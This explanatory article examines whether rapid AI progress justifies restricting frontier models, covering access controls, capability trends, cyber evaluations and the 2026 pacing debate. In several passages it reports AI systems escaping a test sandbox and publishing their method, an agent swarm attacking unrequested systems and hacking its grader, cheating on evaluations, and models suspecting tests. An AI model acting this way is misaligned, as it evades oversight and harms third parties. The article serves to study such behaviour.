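# Does fast AI progress justify restricting a model? Caution, its costs and continued deployment

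## What does it mean to restrict a model because progress is fast?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, also restrict them, for example by training them to refuse some requests, offering them only to approved customers, or delaying their release for some months. They have mostly done so because a model could do something dangerous. In 2026 the speed of AI progress in general became another prominent reason to hold back, even where nobody has measured a particular danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the whole industry to slow the improvement of its models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

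### From training to release

Developers make a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model becomes good at predicting text. GPT-2, an ancestor of today's chatbots, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, as OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It could also translate, summarise and answer questions to some extent, though nobody had trained it to. Developers put weight on testing because they don't write a model's abilities into it and have to find out afterwards what they are.

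The other stage, post-training, shapes behaviour. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, staff usually show the model examples of good answers, including refusals, and then reward it for answers preferred by human raters or by other AI systems judging by written principles.

Testing for dangerous abilities can take place during training, before release and after it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve published safety policies. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards.

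A developer can use a model inside the company long before selling it, or without ever selling it. This internal deployment includes AI research. By mid-2026, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Internal use has its own risks. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, still in internal use, escaped a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its method on public websites.

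A developer usually releases a model by keeping it on its own servers and letting customers send requests, so the developer can filter the traffic, change the rules or withdraw the model. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the parameters, and the developer can no longer restrict the model.

### Three kinds of restriction

Some restrictions govern what a model will do. The simplest is refusal, which developers teach models in post-training. This protection is fairly weak because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, the training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, and users can sometimes use that ability by rewording a request or splitting it into steps. So developers add classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests or answers and flag those on a restricted subject.

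Developers can choose what happens to a flagged request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it decided that if a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead and the user would see a notice. This fallback also applies to suspected distillation, which means collecting one model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. It also admitted that the classifiers were stricter than it would like and would flag some harmless requests. For the time being, most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

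Other restrictions, known as gated access, limit who may use a model. Fable 5, which is on general sale with added safeguards, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic lifts some of those safeguards in Mythos and offers it only to approved organisations, at first the cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in a programme called Project Glasswing. If a bank's security team in the programme and an ordinary subscriber outside it ask the same question about a software flaw, only the bank gets the underlying model's answer. Governments can also influence who gets access. OpenAI first opened its GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government, and released it to the public some weeks later, after the Trump administration had approved a broad release, as Quartz (2026) reported.

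A developer can also restrict a model by delaying its training, internal deployment or release. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic did all three in 2026 and added a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help build its successors. The Frontier Model Forum classes gradual release as access control, along with user verification. Timing deserves its own category, though, because delays in training or internal use restrict the developer rather than its customers.

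All of this falls short of a halt. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing down so that safeguards can catch up, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called an outright stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. Proposals for a pause go back at least to 2023.

### Who makes which model

Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in the first days of September 2026. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and again limited its counterpart, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra, which it rated above Anthropic's best models (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold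 for cybersecurity, but OpenAI still planned to give paying customers access within about a week (Horne, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Date | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February to November 2019 | Everyone, in four sizes, smallest first |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | Project Glasswing partners |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | The public, with classifiers and fallback to Opus 4.8 |
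| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | Approved organisations; same base model as Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Public from July 2026 | Trusted partners, then the public |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | The public |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | Vetted partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | Paying users and software developers, in phases |

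### An early case: GPT-2

The oldest entry in the table is also the best-known early example of a developer withholding a model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a version less than a tenth of the full size, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that holding the model back would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications.

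OpenAI released larger versions in May and August while outside partners studied the model. In one Cornell experiment, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two students at Brown University were among the first to replicate it, according to the university's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). One of them, Vanya Cohen, complained that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such a model was the best tool for detecting its own fakes. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports his remark, along with praise from others for starting a debate about publication and many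 complaints about the publicity.

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other groups had by then published larger models. Developers mostly dropped the practice afterwards. According to The Decoder, they instead tested models, added safeguards and then released them, until Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. Amodei and Jack Clark, who both later co-founded Anthropic, had signed the 2019 announcement.

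The episode is weak evidence for either side of the present dispute. There may have been no visible misuse because the alarm was false or, just as plausibly, because the model was too clumsy to be of much use to a criminal. OpenAI itself expected more misuse once such text became more reliable. Two students were also able to rebuild the model, so nobody could have kept it scarce for long.

### Level and speed

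When OpenAI explained in 2019 why it was restricting GPT-2, it mixed two kinds of reasons. One was that GPT-2 could produce deceptive text at scale. This is a reason based on the model's level of capability, since the model would be limited because it can do something dangerous. The other was that the field needed time to talk. This is closer to a reason based on speed, which compares how fast models improve with how fast something else, such as tests or laws, can change.

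Mythos Preview is a clear case of a model restricted because of its level of capability. The Decoder reports that on a test built from known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. If the next comparable advance were ten years away, those attacks would work just as well, so the model's capability would still be a reason to restrict it, but most of the reason based on the speed of progress would be gone.

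Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model is near the other end. The model does not exist yet, so it has no test results. Amodei wanted more time for safeguards, and said that neither a security incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused the delay.

Many arguments combine a concern about how capable models are with a concern about how fast they are improving. In his September essay, Amodei dwelt on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over much of the internet. The danger in that argument comes from how capable the swarm would be, and the 6 to 12 months comes from how fast AI is progressing.

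Fast progress across the field is also different from a hurried launch, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic said Fable 5's classifiers were broad partly because it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, even if that made the safeguards too broad. That haste was at least partly the company's own choice. On Anthropic's account, more time before the launch might have meant fewer false positives.

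### Too fast for what?

The claim that progress is too fast is incomplete until someone specifies what it is too fast for. Developers and their critics use it to mean three different things, each of which needs different evidence.

*Testing and safeguards cannot keep up.* New abilities arrive before anyone has worked out how to measure them or contain their misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a version of this problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems quickly become more capable while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. A developer who accepts this claim may restrict a model because of what is still unknown about it. Faster work on safeguards would address the problem as well as slower work on capabilities would.

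*Society cannot adapt in time.* Amodei likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in about four years, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at leading AI companies. This claim could hold even if every safeguard worked, because a model that nobody misuses can still disrupt an economy, and voters and legislatures need time to decide how to respond. But governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, which is the other side of the evidence dilemma.

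*The model itself speeds up AI development.* The fear is of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. According to Quartz (2026), Clark and Marina Favaro wrote in June 2026 that AI was already speeding up AI development and might eventually design its own successors. Favaro leads Anthropic's research arm on AI and society. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times, though Amodei said models could not yet build their successors without people.

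The claims about safeguards and society concern who will fall behind at a given pace of progress, while the claim about self-improvement concerns what sets that pace. The self-improvement claim is also partly about the model's level of ability, because evaluators can test for skill at AI research, and METR lists it among the dangers that safety policies most often cover. The claim matters especially for internal deployment, because the people who build the next model work inside the company, and keeping a model from the public does not by itself stop them from using it.

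## Are capabilities growing faster than safeguards?

Testing the claim that safeguards cannot keep up requires measuring how fast both capabilities and safeguards are improving. Nearly every measure of capability shows fast progress, though some show it speeding up in 2026 and others do not. There is less evidence on safeguards, and it is mixed.

### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, researchers measure a model's loss, or log-perplexity, on text it has never seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

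In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Loss can be converted to perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 14% a year afterwards.

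The ratio is so large partly because earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, in part because the loss had kept falling in the years before. The report also gives METR's range for OpenAI as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

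The break may also have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep stretch reflects a backlog and should end once the backlog clears. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Less than a year of data is available after the break, which is not yet enough to distinguish a backlog from a lasting change.

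### Test scores and task lengths

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Researchers have to test finished models to see that kind of progress.

One way to measure capability growth is to combine many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. A statistical model places AI models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale. In this statistical model, scores rise in a straight line with capability, except where a test is so easy that the AI model gets 100% or so hard that it gets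 0%. Researchers can then compare AI models from different years even when no single test suits them both. The best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

METR instead measures how long a task can be, in human time, before a model fails too often. It bases this "time horizon" on how long people take to do a large set of tasks. In METR's original results, the horizon doubled every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measure is therefore better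 at showing how fast models improve than how good they are. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Both measures sped up in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. Neither the Epoch index nor a similar METR index shows a second break in trend in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll, METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, so scores and loss need not move together.

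The 2024 speed-up may not be general either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found none on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Progress has been quickest where a computer can check the answer. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

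Progress in Anthropic's models sped up later than progress in OpenAI's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that its range is 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the change. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

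The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. On this reading, OpenAI's speed of progress doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025. The speed of progress at the industry's frontier did not double twice, as it might have if AI had begun to accelerate its own development on top of the earlier gain. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. That kind of gain happens only once, whereas help from AI could keep growing, so the two readings lead to quite different predictions for 2027.

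### Paid work and research

Other tests try to get closer to real jobs. The Remote Labor Index gives models a wide range of projects like those remote workers are paid to do, and measures the share that each model completes to a professional standard. In October 2025 the best model completed 2.5%. *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Fable 5 reached 16.1% by mid-2026, about twice the score of Opus 4.8. It also describes EdgeBench, a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance. ByteDance chose tasks on which old and new models do about equally well at the first attempt, then measured how quickly each model improves with practice. It found that this learning speed doubles every three months.

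In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks from its staff in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The success rate also depends on which tasks staff delegate. It would rise if researchers learned to pick suitable tasks and fall if they delegated more ambitious ones.

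Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to challenge the benchmarks. He compared the length of task that AI completes with 80% success inside each company with the length predicted by the models' index scores and METR's trend. The predicted length was 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. He adds that OpenAI's actual figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did. This is good evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as a description of office work, which is messier. It does not show that progress is slow, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

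### Simulated break-ins

Faster AI progress increases danger most directly in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and lets models attack them. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of its ten tries. A newer version of the model finished it six times out of ten and also got through a simulated industrial control system three times out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

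AISI then spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier networks, it had no weak path deliberately left for models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

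The rise from 0% to 100% success took one model generation, about ten weeks from the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to the release of GPT-6 Astra. The change was smaller when the security company Irregular tested the same two models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

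Long chains of steps exaggerate this kind of progress, because a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If a model must get 32 steps right in a row, it finishes about 3% of the time with a 90% chance of success at each step, and about 72% of the time with a 99% chance. Real models can go back and retry, so this calculation is only an illustration, but AISI's April results follow the same pattern. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, about a third more than the 16 for Opus 4.6, and was the first model to reach the end, which is what matters to an attacker.

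AISI also tracks how long a cybersecurity task can be before models become unreliable. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. That means the length grows nearly sixfold a year, rather than just under threefold. Later models exceeded the faster trend. However, the estimate assumes a cap on how much text a model may produce, and AISI has since found that raising such caps changes how fast the most advanced models seem to improve.

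### Evidence on safeguards

Safeguards against misuse have a mixed record. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers fell below the standard it wanted for stronger models, and gave this as a reason for delay. In June, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 barely three days after it went on sale, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that let the model be used to search for software flaws. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. By the end of the month, about three weeks later, Anthropic had built a system that it said detects and blocks such attempts with high accuracy, and the government lifted the restriction, the Center for AI Safety reports.

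Developers can't repair an open-weight model's safeguards in copies people have already downloaded, so they need protections that keep working in those copies. They could, for example, remove dangerous material from the training data. In October, AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found that it worked and had few side effects, but that further training might undo it.

The conduct of Anthropic's models has improved sharply on at least one test. Anthropic puts them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing, and records how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than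 other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so some of the fall from 39% could be an effect of the testing, though nobody knows how much.

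Other results from 2026 are worse. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In September it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

How much agents cheat depends heavily on who made them. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security startup Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The models that cheated least include some of the most capable in the world, which is evidence against the idea that more capable models must behave worse. Much of the difference seems to come from what developers do or fail to do. Developers can also improve quickly. Only months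 earlier, METR had detected more cheating on software tasks by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same environment, though METR's test was different from Gray Swan's.

### Faster on which scale?

It would be convenient to compare the capability and safety results to see which have improved more. The table shows two capability results and one safety result, each expressed in two ways.

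| Result | Earlier | Later | Growth in successes | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index projects completed | 2.5% | 16.1% | 6.4 times | 14% |
| OpenAI research tasks completed | 23% | 46% | 2 times | 30% |
| Sandbox scenarios without a violation | 61% | 96.9% | 1.6 times | 92% |

Both capability results grew faster than the safety result if we count successes, but the safety result improved far more than either if we count failures. Both ways of counting are valid. The Center for AI Safety concluded from the first row that leading models' capabilities had "more than quadrupled in eight months", but that row measures the share of projects completed. If many projects were only slightly too hard for earlier models, a small improvement in ability would be enough to complete them.

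*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more generally that AI capability has no scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that a model was a big leap, need such a scale. Every available measure tracks something related to capability, and may stretch or compress differences in it. For example, GPT-4o and o3 are level on loss but 22 points apart on an index. People can still agree that GPT-6 Astra is better at breaking into networks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But they cannot say that it is three times better, or that progress as a whole has doubled in speed, without naming the scale.

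A gain on a benchmark also does not translate directly into danger. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not describe what the public can do with the models, because AISI switched off their cyber safeguards. The test network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Danger can also grow while a model stays the same. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways users get more out of a finished model, such as letting it compute for longer, connecting it to tools or giving it restricted data. For instance, DeepSeek's V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A developer that tests only before release can miss gains like these.

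Even a perfect measure of capability could not be compared directly with safety, because the two have no common unit. The expected harm from accidents is roughly the number of times people run a model, multiplied by the share of runs that go wrong and the damage when one does. The sandbox and cheating tests measure only the share that go wrong. Anthropic's sandbox figure fell about thirteenfold, but if companies ran twenty times as many agents, there would still be more violations than before, and a more capable agent might do more damage with each. Use is growing. By September, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Misuse is different because a determined attacker looks for the weakest safeguard, so average behaviour matters little.

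Time is probably the closest thing to a common measure for capabilities and safeguards. For a particular danger, we can check whether the safeguard was ready when the capability arrived and, if not, how late it was. The capability came first in each of the following three cases. Anthropic took about three weeks to repair Fable 5's safeguards, and the much better-behaved Mythos 5.2 came about five months after Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities and slowed its development until the right safeguards were in place.

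Some of these delays matter more than others because open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones within months. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. A classifier on a developer's own servers can't block misuse of a rival model that people have downloaded, so society may have only about half a year to fix its software before such abilities spread. AISI cautions that this gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in capability, such as that of Mythos Preview.

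## Why would speed be a reason, over and above danger?

Safeguards that arrive weeks or months late give a developer a reason to hold a model back, but the reason seems to be the danger. A developer could wait until tests reveal a dangerous ability and restrict the model then. People who argue from speed think that this will often be too late. Their argument has five premises:

1. The dangerous abilities of AI models are growing quickly and will keep doing so.
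2. People need time to test a model and build safeguards for it, and that time is not shrinking as fast as abilities are growing.
3. A model that outgrows its safeguards could do serious damage that nobody can undo.
4. Developers and governments would use extra time to make that damage less likely.
5. Avoiding the damage is worth more than the benefits lost or postponed.

*Conclusion:* developers should restrict their models, or slow down, before anyone has measured a particular danger.

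There is good evidence that AI abilities are growing rapidly, at least in cybersecurity. The other premises are harder to establish, and someone who agrees that progress is very fast can still reject the conclusion by denying any one of them.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

In June 2026, Amodei still argued mainly from danger. He proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The US government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei thought stricter rules might become necessary fairly soon, but he didn't want us to "get ahead of ourselves". He said laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed the most important risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks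 would take.

By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* is the fullest statement of the argument from speed by any developer, and it rests on two concerns. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Amodei wrote that, left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the models. The second is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside computer systems (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

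He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could work through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This forecast assumes that capability grows while misbehaviour stays the same, which is questionable given how little some of the most capable models cheat in Gray Swan's tests. But one swarm from one careless developer would be enough for the forecast to come true, so it depends less on how well the average model behaves than on how long the slowest developer takes to fix its agents. Amodei seems to agree, because he wants every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

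Amodei also has a commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doesn't want the industry to police itself. Others doubt Anthropic's sincerity. After the company floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

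But Anthropic's main rival has said similar things. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that racing forward regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" given the stakes. This is only modest evidence, since a slowdown that preserved the leaders' positions might suit both companies. Such a motive is a reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check, though it doesn't make any of the premises false. Outsiders can check rather little of the evidence on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

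### How much earlier would a developer have to act?

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how speed and safeguards interact. Suppose capability doubles every D months, and testing a model and building safeguards for it takes T months. Capability then grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) during that work. Suppose also that models become dangerous when they reach 100 on some scale, and that T is six months.

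| Capability doubles every | Growth during the six months | Work must start when capability reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 71 |
| 6 months | 2 times | 50 |
| 3 months | 4 times | 25 |

A developer in the bottom row has three options. It can start restricting its models much earlier, at 25. It can slow capability growth until doubling takes 12 months, which lets it wait until 71. Or it can cut the time for tests and safeguards from six months to about six weeks, which also lets it wait until 71.

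The last two work equally well because only the ratio of T to D matters. Speed alone is not a reason for a bigger margin. If AI helps the people who build tests and safeguards as much as it helps the people who build models, T and D shrink together and the margin stays the same. This is probably the best hope for anyone who wants both fast progress and safety, and if it happens, the premise that safeguards take too long is false.

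T varies widely in practice. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which is long enough for the length of cyber tasks that models can do to double, at the rate AISI estimated in February. Anthropic took about three weeks to repair Fable 5's safeguards, and at the same rate that length would have grown by only about 11%. If a law takes three years to pass and capability doubles every six months, capability grows 64-fold before the law takes effect. The case for slowing down is therefore much weaker for problems that a developer can fix with a better classifier than for problems that need legislation.

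The calculation assumes that capability has a scale on which "twice as much" means something, which is doubtful. It also assumes smooth growth, but success on Zero Energy jumped suddenly. Finally, it assumes that the danger point is known and that T is the same for every model, even though more capable models may be harder to test.

Perhaps most importantly, it assumes that the developer can predict growth. Fast progress would be much less of a problem if everyone foresaw it, because a developer that knows what is coming in a year can start on the safeguards now and doesn't have to restrict anything in the meantime.

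Forecasts go wrong, however, and the same error does more harm when progress is fast. For example, if models become dangerous at a capability level of 100 and safeguards take six months to build, a developer that expects capability to double every six months will start work at 50. If capability instead doubles every three months, models will have reached 200 by the time the safeguards are ready. If capability grew four times more slowly, the developer would expect a doubling in 24 months and see one in 12, so it would start at 84 and finish at 119. The safeguards are three months late in both cases, but the unprotected models end up 100% above the danger level in the fast case and 19% above it in the slow one. If damage rises with capability, speed is therefore a reason for extra caution.

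### Can a harmless ability grow too fast?

Critics can object that speed is still not a separate reason for restriction, because the need for it depends on how capable models are and how sure anyone is about that. If AI models doubled their strength at chess every month, nobody would need to restrict their chess. Developers would have to restrict models' ability to design a new virus even if models took thirty years to learn how.

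For deliberate misuse, this objection is mostly right. Speed matters because it makes test results go out of date and forecasts less reliable, so one could say that the reason for caution is uncertainty, and that speed is one of its causes. Under either description, a developer that wants to allow for uncertainty has to consider how fast AI is progressing.

In practice, the objection does mean that restrictions should be narrow. Fast progress in general is a reason to restrict a particular ability only if that ability tends to grow along with the others. Skill at programming and skill at breaking into computers do seem to grow together. It is much less clear that progress in mathematics or translation is evidence of progress in working with viruses. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 were fairly narrow in this sense, since they covered only a few subjects.

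Speed matters in its own right where society has to adjust. Suppose 3% of workers in an occupation retire or leave each year, and AI eventually eliminates half of the jobs. If this takes 23 years, employers can shrink the workforce just by not replacing people who leave. If it takes two years, only about 6% of workers will have left by then, and employers will have to dismiss around 44% of the original workforce, even though AI ends up equally capable in both cases.

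But this doesn't show that anyone should restrict a model. In his June essay, Amodei wanted policy to gain time by slowing job losses, and suggested wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and grants for training. None of these limits what a model can do. In medicine, he wanted to speed up drug regulation. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, and he feared that a surge of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm it. So he asked regulators to prepare now to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests and trials.

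### What would people do with the extra time?

A slowdown is useful only if people use the extra time. Amodei judges any slowdown by this test, and he thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause failed it. Models at that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers had no such behaviour to study. He compares trying to study it then to learning about human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

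*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes four uses Amodei names for the extra time. The first is operational excellence, which includes better monitoring and sandboxes, and cleaner training environments and data. The second is alignment, which means training models to behave as intended. The third is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, somewhat as a brain scan shows activity in a brain. The fourth is testing, which needs a wider range of evaluations because more capable models get better at seeming aligned while hiding problems.

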